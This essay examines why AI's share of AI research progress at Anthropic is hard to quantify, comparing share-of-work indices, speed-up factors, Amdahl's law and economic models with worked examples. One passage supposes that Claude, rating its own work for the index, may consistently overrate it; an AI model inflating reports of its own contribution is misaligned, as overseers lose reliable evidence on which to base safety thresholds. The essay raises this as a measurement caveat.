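# Why it is hard to put a percentage on AI's share of research progress

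## What a share of research progress could mean

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. The companies that build the most capable systems now use their own models for part of this work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated two months later that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress.

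The two figures measure different things. The 26% is a fraction of the work. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, rounds it to a quarter and describes it as research that Claude does end to end while people supervise. The 80% is a fraction of a change in speed. A company could report 26% and 80%, or the reverse, without contradicting itself. Neither number measures what most readers probably have in mind, which is how much of today's progress would be missing without AI's help.

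### What the work consists of

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into four stages. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to try first. They design experiments, which involves writing code, debugging it and assembling data. They run the experiments, which for a large training run means spreading the computation over many machines and watching for failures. Then they analyse the results and get further ideas from them.

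*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, sorts much the same activities by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, set priorities and interpret unexpected results, while research engineers write the code, fix bugs and keep experiments from crashing. At the time of the workshop, AI tools seemed most valuable for engineering work, especially coding.

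The two groups differ on what counts as AI R&D. Chan and colleagues include research on safety and security. Toner and colleagues define it as work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, including the design and manufacture of better hardware. So a percentage "of AI R&D" can have quite different denominators depending on the definition.

### Four quantities

The *share of work* is the fraction of research tasks, hours or code that AI performs. It is harder to measure than it sounds. An early forum post, *Request for help with economic analysis related to AI forecasting*, looks for a trend line for the share of AI R&D that computers do, and describes why the obvious methods fail. Counting tasks fails because the tasks change. Researchers might have to solve a lot of integrals for one generation of systems and none for the next. Counting money fails because when a computation gets cheaper,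 the computers' part of the budget falls even though they do as much as before.

Lines of code are easy to count. In the second quarter of 2026, each Anthropic engineer produced eight times as many lines per day as in earlier years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity rather than quality.

The *speed-up factor* is the rate of progress with AI divided by the rate there would be without it. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

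The *share of progress* is the fraction of current progress that would be missing without AI. It follows directly from the speed-up factor. Let R be the present rate of progress and N the rate without AI, so that the speed-up factor s is R/N. The missing part is R − N, and as a fraction of the present rate it is

(R − N)/R = 1 − N/R = 1 − 1/s.

A speed-up factor of 1.25 gives a share of 20%, a factor of 2 gives 50%, a factor of 4 gives 75% and a factor of 10 gives 90%. The share reaches 100% only if research would stop without AI. It is also a poor guide to speed near the top of the range, where a rise from 90% to 95% means going from ten to twenty times as fast.

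The last quantity, the *share of the acceleration*, measures what fraction of the increase in the rate of progress since an earlier period is due to AI. If the earlier rate was E and AI contributed nothing to it, the share is (R − N)/(R − E).

These measures can differ widely. Suppose a company's progress was 10 points a year on some scale and is now 15, and that without AI it would still be 10. AI then accounts for the whole increase, so its share of the acceleration is 100%. Its share of progress is 5 out of 15, or a third, and the speed-up factor is 1.5. These figures don't determine AI's share of the work. AI might write nearly all the code and save enough time to add 5 points a year, or it might add the same amount by doing a twentieth of the tasks, if those tasks had been holding everyone else up.

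The result changes if the company's pace would have changed even without AI. It might have bought more chips and reached 12 points a year anyway. Or the remaining ideas might have been harder to find than the earlier ones, slowing progress to 8 points a year.

| Rate without AI (earlier rate 10, present rate 15) | Speed-up factor | Share of progress | Share of the acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
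| 12 | 1.25 | 20% | 60% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 33% | 100% |
| 8 | 1.88 | 47% | 140% |

The 140% in the last row is correct. AI supplies 7 points, but the rate rose by only 5 because it would have fallen by 2 without AI. A share of the acceleration can therefore exceed 100%, unlike an ordinary share of a whole. It also becomes very unstable when the acceleration is small, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero.

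AI's share of progress depends on its share of the acceleration and on how large the acceleration was. If the present rate is k times the earlier one, AI's share of progress is its share of the acceleration multiplied by 1 − 1/k. For example, if AI causes 80% of a doubling, it supplies 80% of one half, or 40%, of current progress. The speed-up factor is then 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7.

The conversion assumes that AI did nothing in the earlier period, which is doubtful for recent years. If AI was already helping then, the conversion gives too low a figure. Suppose that AI supplied 1 of the earlier 10 points in the invented case, and that the rate without any AI would be 9 both then and now. AI's contribution has grown from 1 point to 6. That growth still accounts for the whole 5-point increase, but AI's share of current progress is 40% rather than a third.

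### A speed-up of what?

People also apply speed-up factors to different things, and comparing these factors causes much confusion. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI tools, the median reported change in speed was 3x, but the same respondents' median reported change in the value of their work was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the measure. Under the formula, the change in speed would make AI responsible for 67% of what these people get done, and the change in value would make it responsible for between 29% and 50%.

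Researchers' output also differs from the progress of a whole company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to one such claim about an Anthropic model, precisely defines what a factor of 4 would mean for staff. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its present situation and one in which all its technical employees had no AI but worked four hours for every hour that passed, without burning out. The definition covers meetings and thinking as well as typing. Kwa (2026) tries to use the eightfold rise in code to estimate how much researchers' total effective output has grown, and concludes that coding agents alone must have more than doubled it. He assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him.

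In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons in the opposite direction, from the company's progress back to its researchers. She starts from the premise that a model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on "compute multipliers", better methods that get more out of the same computing power. Suppose each had been contributing one unit of growth a year. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, the methods' contribution must rise from one unit to three for the total to double from two to four. Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast.

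Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, output rises only with the square root of labour in the standard economic model she uses (a Cobb-Douglas function). Speeding up the discovery of methods by a factor of 2 to 3 therefore requires speeding up labour by a factor of 4 to 9. She raises this to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, and she calls the result very uncertain.

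The assumptions are rough and debatable, but the structure of the argument seems right, and it matters for interpreting any published percentage. On Cotra's numbers, researchers' labour speeds up by a factor of about 10 in the same situation where the company's progress speeds up by a factor of 2. The formula turns the first factor into 90% and the second into 50%, but only the 50% is a share of progress as defined above.

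### The rate that nobody observes

Everything so far has relied on N, the rate without AI, which was given in the invented case. In reality, N is a *counterfactual*, a specified account of what would have happened if one thing had been different. *Attribution* means assigning part of an outcome to one of its causes, which here means deciding how much of the difference between two rates to credit to AI. The usual obstacle is *confounding*, where the effects of two causes are mixed because both changed at the same time. For example, a company's models might improve in the same year that it hires staff and buys chips.

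The earlier rate E, by contrast, is on record, so an evaluator can find out whether progress has accelerated without knowing why. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR asked separately whether the growth of Anthropic's internal capabilities had accelerated and how much of that was attributable to AI. Even the first question requires a scale for measuring progress.

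### Progress has no natural unit

The basic tool for measuring AI models is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it. Benzinga reports that Anthropic had become less confident in its own assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate" in this way. A *capability index* gets around this problem by combining many benchmarks into a single score for a model, so that new and harder tests can replace old ones while the series continues. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Anthropic has an internal version, AECI, which METR used to measure the company's acceleration.

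One standard way to construct such a score comes from the statistics of school examinations. Each model gets a number for its ability and each test a number for its difficulty, and a computer searches for the numbers that best reproduce the results. This makes it possible to compare two models that have no test in common. The zero point and the size of a point are conventions, as they are for temperature. If progress doubled on one scale, it also doubled after a conversion like the one from Celsius to Fahrenheit. But a conversion that stretches some parts of the scale more than others can change that result.

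Suppose a model line scores 10, then 20 a year later, then 40 a year after that. In points, it gained 10 in the first year and 20 in the second, so progress became twice as fast. On a logarithmic scale, the two gains are equal because the score doubled each year, and progress did not accelerate. Both descriptions are correct, and the scores alone give no reason to prefer either. A claim that progress is "twice as fast" is therefore incomplete without a scale.

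Expressing the result in years has the same problem. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year". But the recent year covered new ground, from 20 to 40 in the example, so there is no record of how long that stretch used to take, and one has to estimate it by extending the old trend. The old trend would have taken two years to cover it if extended in points, and one year if extended in logarithms.

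AI's share of progress also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a line of models starts the year with a score of 20 and reaches 40 with AI's help, but would have reached 30 without it. AI supplied half the gain if we measure in points, but about 42% if we measure in logarithms.

These problems arise in real measurements of AI progress. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* discusses the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a person would need for them. This length grows multiplicatively, and according to the post's title it was growing tenfold each year. As a check, the post looks at the same period on the Epoch index, where the rate of progress roughly doubled in early 2024. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a debate in Silicon Valley over whether progress is exponential or faster than exponential. Exponential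 growth has a constant rate on a logarithmic scale but an ever-rising rate in the original units. The people in that debate have therefore already settled on the logarithmic scale, and they disagree about whether progress is accelerating on that scale.

A commenter on the early forum post about economic analysis gave an example that supports the opposite conclusion. AI research has become much more productive when measured by the hours of human work needed to reach a given level of performance, but the improvement is much less visible when measured by the effort needed to halve the remaining errors.

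"Effective compute" may be a better-founded unit. Toner and colleagues mention that some companies track it. It is based on the amount of computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance in training, so a method that halves that amount counts as a doubling, whatever the benchmark scores are. This unit has a physical meaning, but it doesn't measure how much a doubling is worth to anyone who uses the model.

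The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of scale. According to Infobae, METR warned that AECI covers tasks whose answers are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement. AECI could also understate the improvement, since Rodriguez reports METR's observation that the rise in mathematics scores has not sped up much, even as AI helps to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for Anthropic's acceleration, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 if one includes models from other laboratories. If AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration in each case, the conversion above puts its share of progress between 7% and 52%.

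### Who wants the percentage, and for what

AI companies need some such number because they have written it into their safety rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's precautions to levels of capability. Cotra summarises one threshold in the July 2026 version as having two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D, and the doubling must be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to growth in computing power or other inputs.

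The first part compares the present with the past. The statement in the August risk report, as Benzinga gives it, compares the present with a world without AI, and the two comparisons can give different results. If a company's progress has gone from 10 to 20 points a year, and would be at 14 without AI, its rate has doubled but AI has sped it up by a factor of only 1.4. Whether the company has crossed a threshold of "twice as fast" depends on which comparison the threshold uses. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

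A threshold on the share of work would have a different weakness, because a company that waited for AI to do all the work could miss a large change in speed before then. In its review of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, METR (2026) objected that the report's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated.

Forecasters want to know AI's share of research progress because of a possible feedback loop. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the better AI speeds it up further. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that this would end in an "intelligence explosion". Toner and colleagues describe a version in which AI at first makes research perhaps 20% more productive, then ten times, then a hundred times. In other versions they describe, the gains run out early, or the tasks that AI cannot do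 limit the overall speed. An acceleration caused by a larger budget for chips would be little help in telling which version is right, so forecasters need to know how much of an acceleration comes from AI and how that share is changing. In Cotra's model, even a large boost from AI would not sustain the faster pace if it stayed constant, because each new idea takes more work to find than the last.

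Governments and the public have a simpler interest in knowing how much time they have. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the pace of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase, and that outsiders find it difficult to judge that pace because most of the research happens inside the companies. The cause of the acceleration hardly matters for this purpose, since a regulator with half as long to prepare is in the same position whether AI or a new data centre is responsible.

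The share of work also matters to regulators because it can affect human oversight. Chan and colleagues ask whether people still understand and control the research process, and they say policymakers may have to consider rules on a minimum level of human involvement. If a model writes most of a company's code and nobody reviews it carefully, that is a problem for oversight even if the model speeds up progress very little.

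All of these users currently depend on what the companies choose to release, which Toner and colleagues call patchy. Outside evaluators have only partly helped. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the decision by arguing that explaining what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too.

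## Why the share of work done by AI is not its share of progress

The 26% that Anthropic reported comes from the R&D Automation Index, a prototype that Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced in September 2026. To calculate it, Anthropic lists the types of task in its AI R&D and gives each a weight. It then looks through internal records of how staff did the work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, these include workplace chats on Slack. A rater, usually Claude itself, places the work on a scale from AL0 to AL5, and the share at each level is the combined weight of the work at that level.

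The scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which rates research tasks from 0 to 5 by how much of each one AI can do.

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | Under 10% for AL0 to AL2 together |
| AL1 | Helps now and then, for example by looking something up | |
| AL2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of it and reviews everything | |
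| AL3 | Does large parts under close direction while a person makes the decisions | Over 64% |
| AL4 | Completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves | 26% |
| AL5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | 0% |

Mint reports that less than 1% of the work was at AL4 in February 2026. By August, more than 90% was at AL3 or above, including 26% at AL4, so more than 64% was at AL3.

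Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models, but the index doesn't measure speed. To estimate a speedup from it, we would need to know how long the work would have taken without AI, how long it takes now, and whether something else is holding the research up.

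### How the list, the weights and the rater affect the result

A laboratory can get different figures for the share of its work at AL4 on the same day, depending on how it weights and divides that work. Suppose it divides its research into four types: writing code, running experiments, analysing results and choosing what to study next. AI leads the coding and does less of the other three. With equal weights, 25% of the work is at AL4. If coding took half of everyone's time before AI, weights based on those hours give 50%. If AI has made coding so quick that it now takes only a tenth of their time, weights based on present hours give 10%. If the laboratory keeps the weights equal but splits coding into writing, debugging and testing, three of its six types are at AL4, which gives 50%.

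A standard list of tasks would at least stop companies from drawing the boundaries between tasks wherever they liked. Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a database that breaks down about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. The entry closest to AI research is the one for computer and information research scientists. Epoch AI points out that the first task in that entry, analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, could cover almost anything an AI engineer does.

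Epoch AI therefore proposes a list of tasks for AI R&D alone. The first version has more than sixty tasks in six categories. One category, operations, covers monitoring training runs, maintaining large computer clusters, and keeping models available to customers. Researchers could use the list to track the fraction of tasks that AI has automated, or to ask staff how much AI helps with each one.

Epoch AI split a task whenever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. This rule suits forecasting, but it makes the number of entries a poor guide to the amount of work. A job gets many entries if its parts differ greatly in difficulty for AI, but only one if it is uniform, however long it takes. A standard list of tasks therefore still needs weights from another source.

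The list of human tasks also goes out of date. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo that summarises the main findings, which AI systems might not need if they can communicate with each other in other ways. It also accepts that future systems may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, in which case the list would miss what matters.

The rater's judgment matters a lot because so much of Anthropic's work falls just below the boundary between AL3 and AL4. AL3 means doing large parts of a task under close direction, and AL4 means doing most of it from a general request. The boundary between them isn't sharp, and Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. A more generous rater who moved a tenth of the AL3 work up a level would raise the 26% to about 32%, while a stricter one who moved a quarter of the AL4 work down would lower it to less than 20%.

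Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for measuring AI's share of the work and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries a risk. If Claude consistently overrates its own work by a little, the percentage will be too high, but the direction of the trend should still be right. Changing the rater between two dates would be worse, because the change could account for part of the rise. Anthropic could test for both problems by having people rate a random sample of the records without telling them which month each record came from.

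Using AL4 as the threshold also makes the rise look sudden. Suppose all the work had been spread evenly between AL3 and AL4, and the ratings ignored fractions of a level. If AI then got better at everything by about a quarter of a level, the share at AL4 would go from zero to 26%. A modest, general improvement could therefore produce the jump that Anthropic reported between February and August. So could a large improvement in a quarter of the work, and the index would be the same in both cases.

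### From hours to speed

Suppose that the index measured time perfectly. Let a piece of research take one unit of time without AI, and let AI speed up a fraction f of it by a factor of k. The part that AI doesn't touch still takes 1 − f. The rest now takes f/k. The new total is (1 − f) + f/k, so the speed-up factor is

s = 1/((1 − f) + f/k).

This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that describes the gain from speeding up one part of a program. If AI does half of the work ten times as fast, the whole runs 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.82, times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the whole would be only twice as fast. The other half is a *bottleneck*, a step that limits the speed of the whole however fast the other steps become.

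Anthropic presents its 26% figure as a share of work, and the index's weights should not be read as time. If 26% of researchers' time fell to zero, the speed-up factor would be 1/0.74, or 1.35. Even if the weights were hours, 1.35 would be too high in one respect, because people still have to spend time supervising AL4 tasks and approving the results. It would be too low in another, because most of the remaining 74% is at AL3, where AI does large parts of the job and presumably saves some time.

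The fraction f in Amdahl's law is the share of hours a task took before AI. In the example with a speed-up factor of 1.82, coding went from 50 hours in 100 to 5 hours in 55, which is 9% of the new total. Using this 9% for f would give a factor of 1.09. The correct formula for a present share of time, g, is (1 − g) + gk, because each hour now spent on the faster tasks replaces k hours of work without AI. For tasks that AI has made ten times as fast, a 26% share of hours gives a speed-up factor of 1.31 if the share was measured before AI and 3.34 if it is measured today.

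Applying the formula for the share of progress, 1 − 1/s, to Amdahl's law gives

share of progress = f(1 − 1/k).

The share of work equals the share of progress when tasks are weighted by the hours they took before AI, the tasks AI does now take people no time, and only people's time limits the research. A 26% share of the work would then be a 26% share of progress. None of these conditions holds exactly in a real company, and the last may be the furthest from the truth.

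Amdahl's law also assumes that the remaining work stays the same size, but AI can add to it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic now that Claude writes so much of it. Suppose a project used to take 50 hours of coding, 10 of review and 40 of everything else. Coding ten times as fast cuts the total from 100 hours to 55. If there is now twice as much code to review, the total is 65 hours and the speed-up factor falls from 1.82 to 1.54.

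AI can also take over some of the review. Anthropic has an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change to its code. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public chat service. By that estimate, it would have missed the other two thirds, which is a reason to keep people involved.

### Working around a bottleneck

Amdahl's law gives a rather pessimistic estimate of the overall speedup because it assumes that a piece of research needs every task in fixed proportions. Researchers can often do more of the tasks that now take little effort and less of those that still take a lot. For example, a team that used to think hard about which of ten variants to test might now test all ten.

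*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) presents a model that accounts for this. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among many tasks, some of which machines can do. Its rate of progress depends on the share of tasks that machines do (γ), how productive the machines are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The machines' cost advantage (C) is how much more a dollar achieves on those tasks when the laboratory spends it on machines instead of wages.

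The strength of the bottlenecks depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. It is 0 when research needs the tasks in fixed proportions, and it rises as they become easier to substitute. Dividing Jones's rate of progress by the rate of a laboratory without machines gives the speed-up factor

s = [(1 − γ) + γ/C^b]^(−1/b), where b = 1 − σ.

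When σ is 0, b is 1 and the formula is Amdahl's law with C in place of k. The bottlenecks weaken as σ approaches 1.

| Elasticity σ | Half the tasks, C = 10 | Half the tasks, C unlimited | 26% of tasks, C = 10 | 26% of tasks, C unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.82 | 2 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 4 | 1.48 | 1.83 |
| Approaching 1 | 3.16 | No limit | 1.82 | No limit |

A share of tasks determines little on its own. In the 26% column, the factor can be 1.31 or 1.82 with the same AI cost advantage, depending entirely on how the tasks fit together.

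The cost advantage matters just as much. In Jones's model, a laboratory gives a task to a machine only if a dollar spent on the machine achieves at least as much as a dollar spent on wages. When the two are equal, C is 1 and the formula gives a speed-up factor of 1 for every value of γ, so research would go no faster even if AI did 90% of the tasks. Any task that AI has only just become good enough to take over is close to this point, so AI's share of the work can rise rapidly while research barely speeds up. The gains come later, as AI gets better at the tasks it already does.

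Jones also derives a rule for those later gains. If AI becomes 1% more productive at the tasks it does, the rate of progress rises at first by 1% multiplied by the machines' share of research spending. If machines take 30% of the budget, making AI 10% more productive speeds up progress by about 3%. With bottlenecks, the machines' share of spending falls as they improve, because human work becomes relatively more expensive. Each further improvement then helps less, unless AI also takes over new tasks.

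Spending is therefore more informative than a count of tasks. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the capital share of AI R&D spending, along with how researchers divide their time. But Jones's machines include any research equipment, so an AI company that buys more chips for its experiments raises the capital share even if AI has not taken over any task from a researcher.

### What eight times as much code is worth

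Anthropic has published more data on code than on any other part of AI R&D. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent. Anthropic also reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer, but it gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025 in one place and 2024 in another. The choice makes some difference, because output was flat until the end of 2024 and then began to rise.

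If an engineer used to merge 100 lines of code a day and now merges 800, and Claude writes exactly 80% of them, the engineer still writes 160 lines a day, more than before. Claude would have to write 87.5% for human output to stay the same. The true share may well be that high, since Anthropic gives only a lower bound. Either way, most of Claude's code adds to what people used to write, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that AI has taken over 80% of the old job of coding.

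Kwa estimates that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that researchers spent about half their time on code before AI. In the simplest version of his model, which is again Cobb-Douglas, the value of their work is the square root of the product of code and everything else. If researchers produce eight times as much code and everything else stays the same, their work is √8, or about 2.83, times as valuable.

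This answer hardly depends on σ, the ease of substituting code for other work, because researchers shift their time when coding gets faster. Kwa's equations give the following results for an eightfold rise in code.

| Elasticity σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent on coding | Researcher's total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

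If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time away from coding, so producing eight times as much code requires AI to make each hour of coding vastly more productive. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their day coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. These effects nearly cancel. The data also rule out the possibility that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. In that case, people who used to spend half their time on other work could at most double that work, so they would have no use for more than twice as much code.

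This argument is clever and its algebra seems sound, but its weakness is the eightfold rise in lines of code. Kwa himself considers that AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In an early trial by METR, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. With his middle value of 1.83, the eightfold rise becomes a 4.4-fold rise in useful code, and taking the square root lowers the estimated multiplier on researchers' output to about 2.1.

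Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter, and he doesn't think the newer models are that much wordier. A colleague who read his draft was less convinced. If AI is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of the code is of very low value, only about 2.5 times as much real code remains. The model then gives a factor of roughly 1.6, which is too low to support the conclusion that output has more than doubled.

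There is a good economic reason to expect a lot of low-value code. When a task takes less time, people do more of it, until the last unit is worth only slightly more than the time it takes. Suppose a researcher makes ten charts a week, at an hour each. AI cuts the time to three minutes, and she now makes sixty. She saves 57 minutes on each of the first ten, or 9.5 hours in total. The other fifty were not worth an hour of her time, or she would have made them already, but they are presumably worth at least three minutes. So the benefit is between 9.5 and 57 hours a week. Multiplying all sixty charts by the time saved on each gives the top of that range.

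Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic lists them as an example of work that would not have happened otherwise. If the company would never have spent four years of an engineer's time on these errors, AI didn't save it four years.

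Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap between activity and results. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Very roughly, code would need a weight of about a quarter in Kwa's simple model, instead of his half, to turn a 2.8-fold rise in activity into a 1.3-fold rise in releases. With that weight, an eightfold rise in code would increase a researcher's output by a factor of 1.7. The weight may well be too low, because the 180% is a maximum while the 30% is not, and because a release can be larger or better than the one before it. AI research is also different from ordinary software development. Still, these results make it hard to treat lines of code as a measure of progress.

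### Researchers and chips

The discussion so far has assumed that research is limited only by what researchers can get done. Cotra's calculation also included computing power for experiments, which doesn't grow tenfold when a researcher has ten times as many ideas. Anthropic itself argues that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how many experiments a company can run and how quickly it gets results.

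Economists often describe such a combination with a constant-elasticity formula. Let L be the effective amount of research labour and K the computing power for experiments, both equal to 1 before AI, and let a be the weight of labour. Research output is then

Y = [a·L^r + (1 − a)·K^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ measures how easily labour can replace computing power. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function that Cotra uses. Suppose AI makes labour ten times as effective, the number of chips stays the same, and labour and computing power have equal weights. Research output rises by a factor of 4.33 if σ is 2, 3.16 if σ is 1, and 1.82 if σ is 0.5. In the last case, even unlimited labour could not more than double research output.

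Jones's laboratory would avoid part of this limit by moving money from wages to machines. That works over a few years, but a company already using all its chips has to rely on those same chips next month.

Kwa takes this step as well, using researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that labour has a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. With σ at 1, Kwa's factor of 2.83 for researchers becomes 1.77 for the company's research as a whole, which would put AI's share of progress at about 43%. With the same weights but σ at 0.5, the factor becomes 1.55 and the share about 36%. Both shares are sizeable but well below the 80% of code that Claude writes, and they still depend on taking the eightfold rise at face value.

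AI can also get more work out of the same chips, but splitting progress into labour and computing power hides this. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it the code for training a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. A speed-up like Claude Mythos Preview's on real experiments would be equivalent to buying a great many chips, and AI's contribution would be much larger than the labour term suggests. But I don't expect anything close to 52x there, because a company's engineers have usually removed the obvious waste from the code that costs the most to run.

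### When a small share of the work carries most of the value

The reasoning above assumes that AI does a task faster than a person and equally well. If AI does the task better, a small part of the work can account for a much larger share of the progress than of the time.

Suppose a group runs 100 experiments a month, 10 of them lead to an improvement, and deciding what to run takes 5% of the group's time. If AI makes those decisions instantly but no better than people do, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of about 1.05 times. If AI's choices raise the number of successes to 20, progress doubles, and AI is responsible for half of it while doing 5% of the work. Conversely, AI could carry out nearly all of the experiments while their value still depended mainly on the people who chose them.

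An Anthropic project from April 2026 comes close to the reverse case. AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. Measured in hours, AI did close to 100% of the work behind the agents' result. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers, and Anthropic says the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to its full-scale models. The project could therefore have added very little to the company's progress.

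How much AI's large share of the execution contributes to progress depends on how much of the value of AI research lies in choosing what to do. Anthropic says that big ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental, as researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If that is right, AI's share of the execution should translate into a good part of the progress. If a few good decisions account for most of the improvement in each new model, it should translate into much less. Counting the tasks at AL4 can't show which is true, because a decision that saves a month of wasted experiments and a routine bug fix can each be a single entry on the list.

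There is some evidence that AI is also getting better at making research decisions. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had chosen an unproductive direction, showed its models the work up to that point, and had them suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 as better in 51% of cases, and the one from Claude Mythos Preview in 64%. Anthropic picked moments where the human choice left room for improvement, so the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. A fairer comparison would also include moments when the researchers were right.

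## What would have happened without AI

All of these models compare research with AI to research without it. For a single task, the comparison is easy to picture, because a researcher can close the chat window and do the task by hand. For a whole company, "without AI" could mean several things. The company might lose its AI tools tomorrow. The tools might never have existed, in which case the company would have spent the money on something else. They might have stopped improving a year ago. Or the company might lack them while its competitors kept theirs.

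Suppose a company's progress is now 20 points a year. The table uses an invented rate for each case.

| Meaning of "without AI" | Rate without AI | Share of progress | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools disappear tomorrow | 8 | 60% | 2.5 |
| The tools never existed and the money went elsewhere | 12 | 40% | 1.67 |
| The tools stayed at last year's level | 16 | 20% | 1.25 |
| Only this laboratory lacks the tools | 14 | 30% | 1.43 |

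AI's share of the same company's progress ranges from 20% to 60% across the rows. In August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled its pace. The same statement about this invented company would be false if "without AI" means losing the tools tomorrow, and true if it means never having had them.

### What stays the same

If the tools disappear tomorrow, the company keeps its staff, its chips, its code and everything it has learned, including what AI helped it learn. But its researchers may be out of practice at writing code, and they would have to maintain a lot of code they didn't write. Progress could therefore fall below the pace of a company that had never used AI, which is why this case has the lowest rate in the table. The pace would probably recover as people relearned the work and the company hired more of them, so the figure for the first month could differ a lot from that for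 the first year.

If the tools had never existed, Anthropic would have had years to adapt by training more engineers and writing better conventional software. But it would also lack every discovery that AI had made possible, and if those discoveries were important enough, its research could be even slower than if the tools were suddenly withdrawn. This case is strange for an AI company, because Anthropic sells the same models that its researchers use. Without Claude, it would have had little money for extra engineers or software. To keep the company in business, we have to imagine models that customers will pay for but that are useless for research, even though the ability to write code is valuable to both customers and researchers.

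Keeping the tools at last year's level removes only the latest improvement, so the 20% in the table is not AI's whole contribution. But it may be the most useful figure for studying the feedback loop, that is, how much a better model speeds up the work on the next one.

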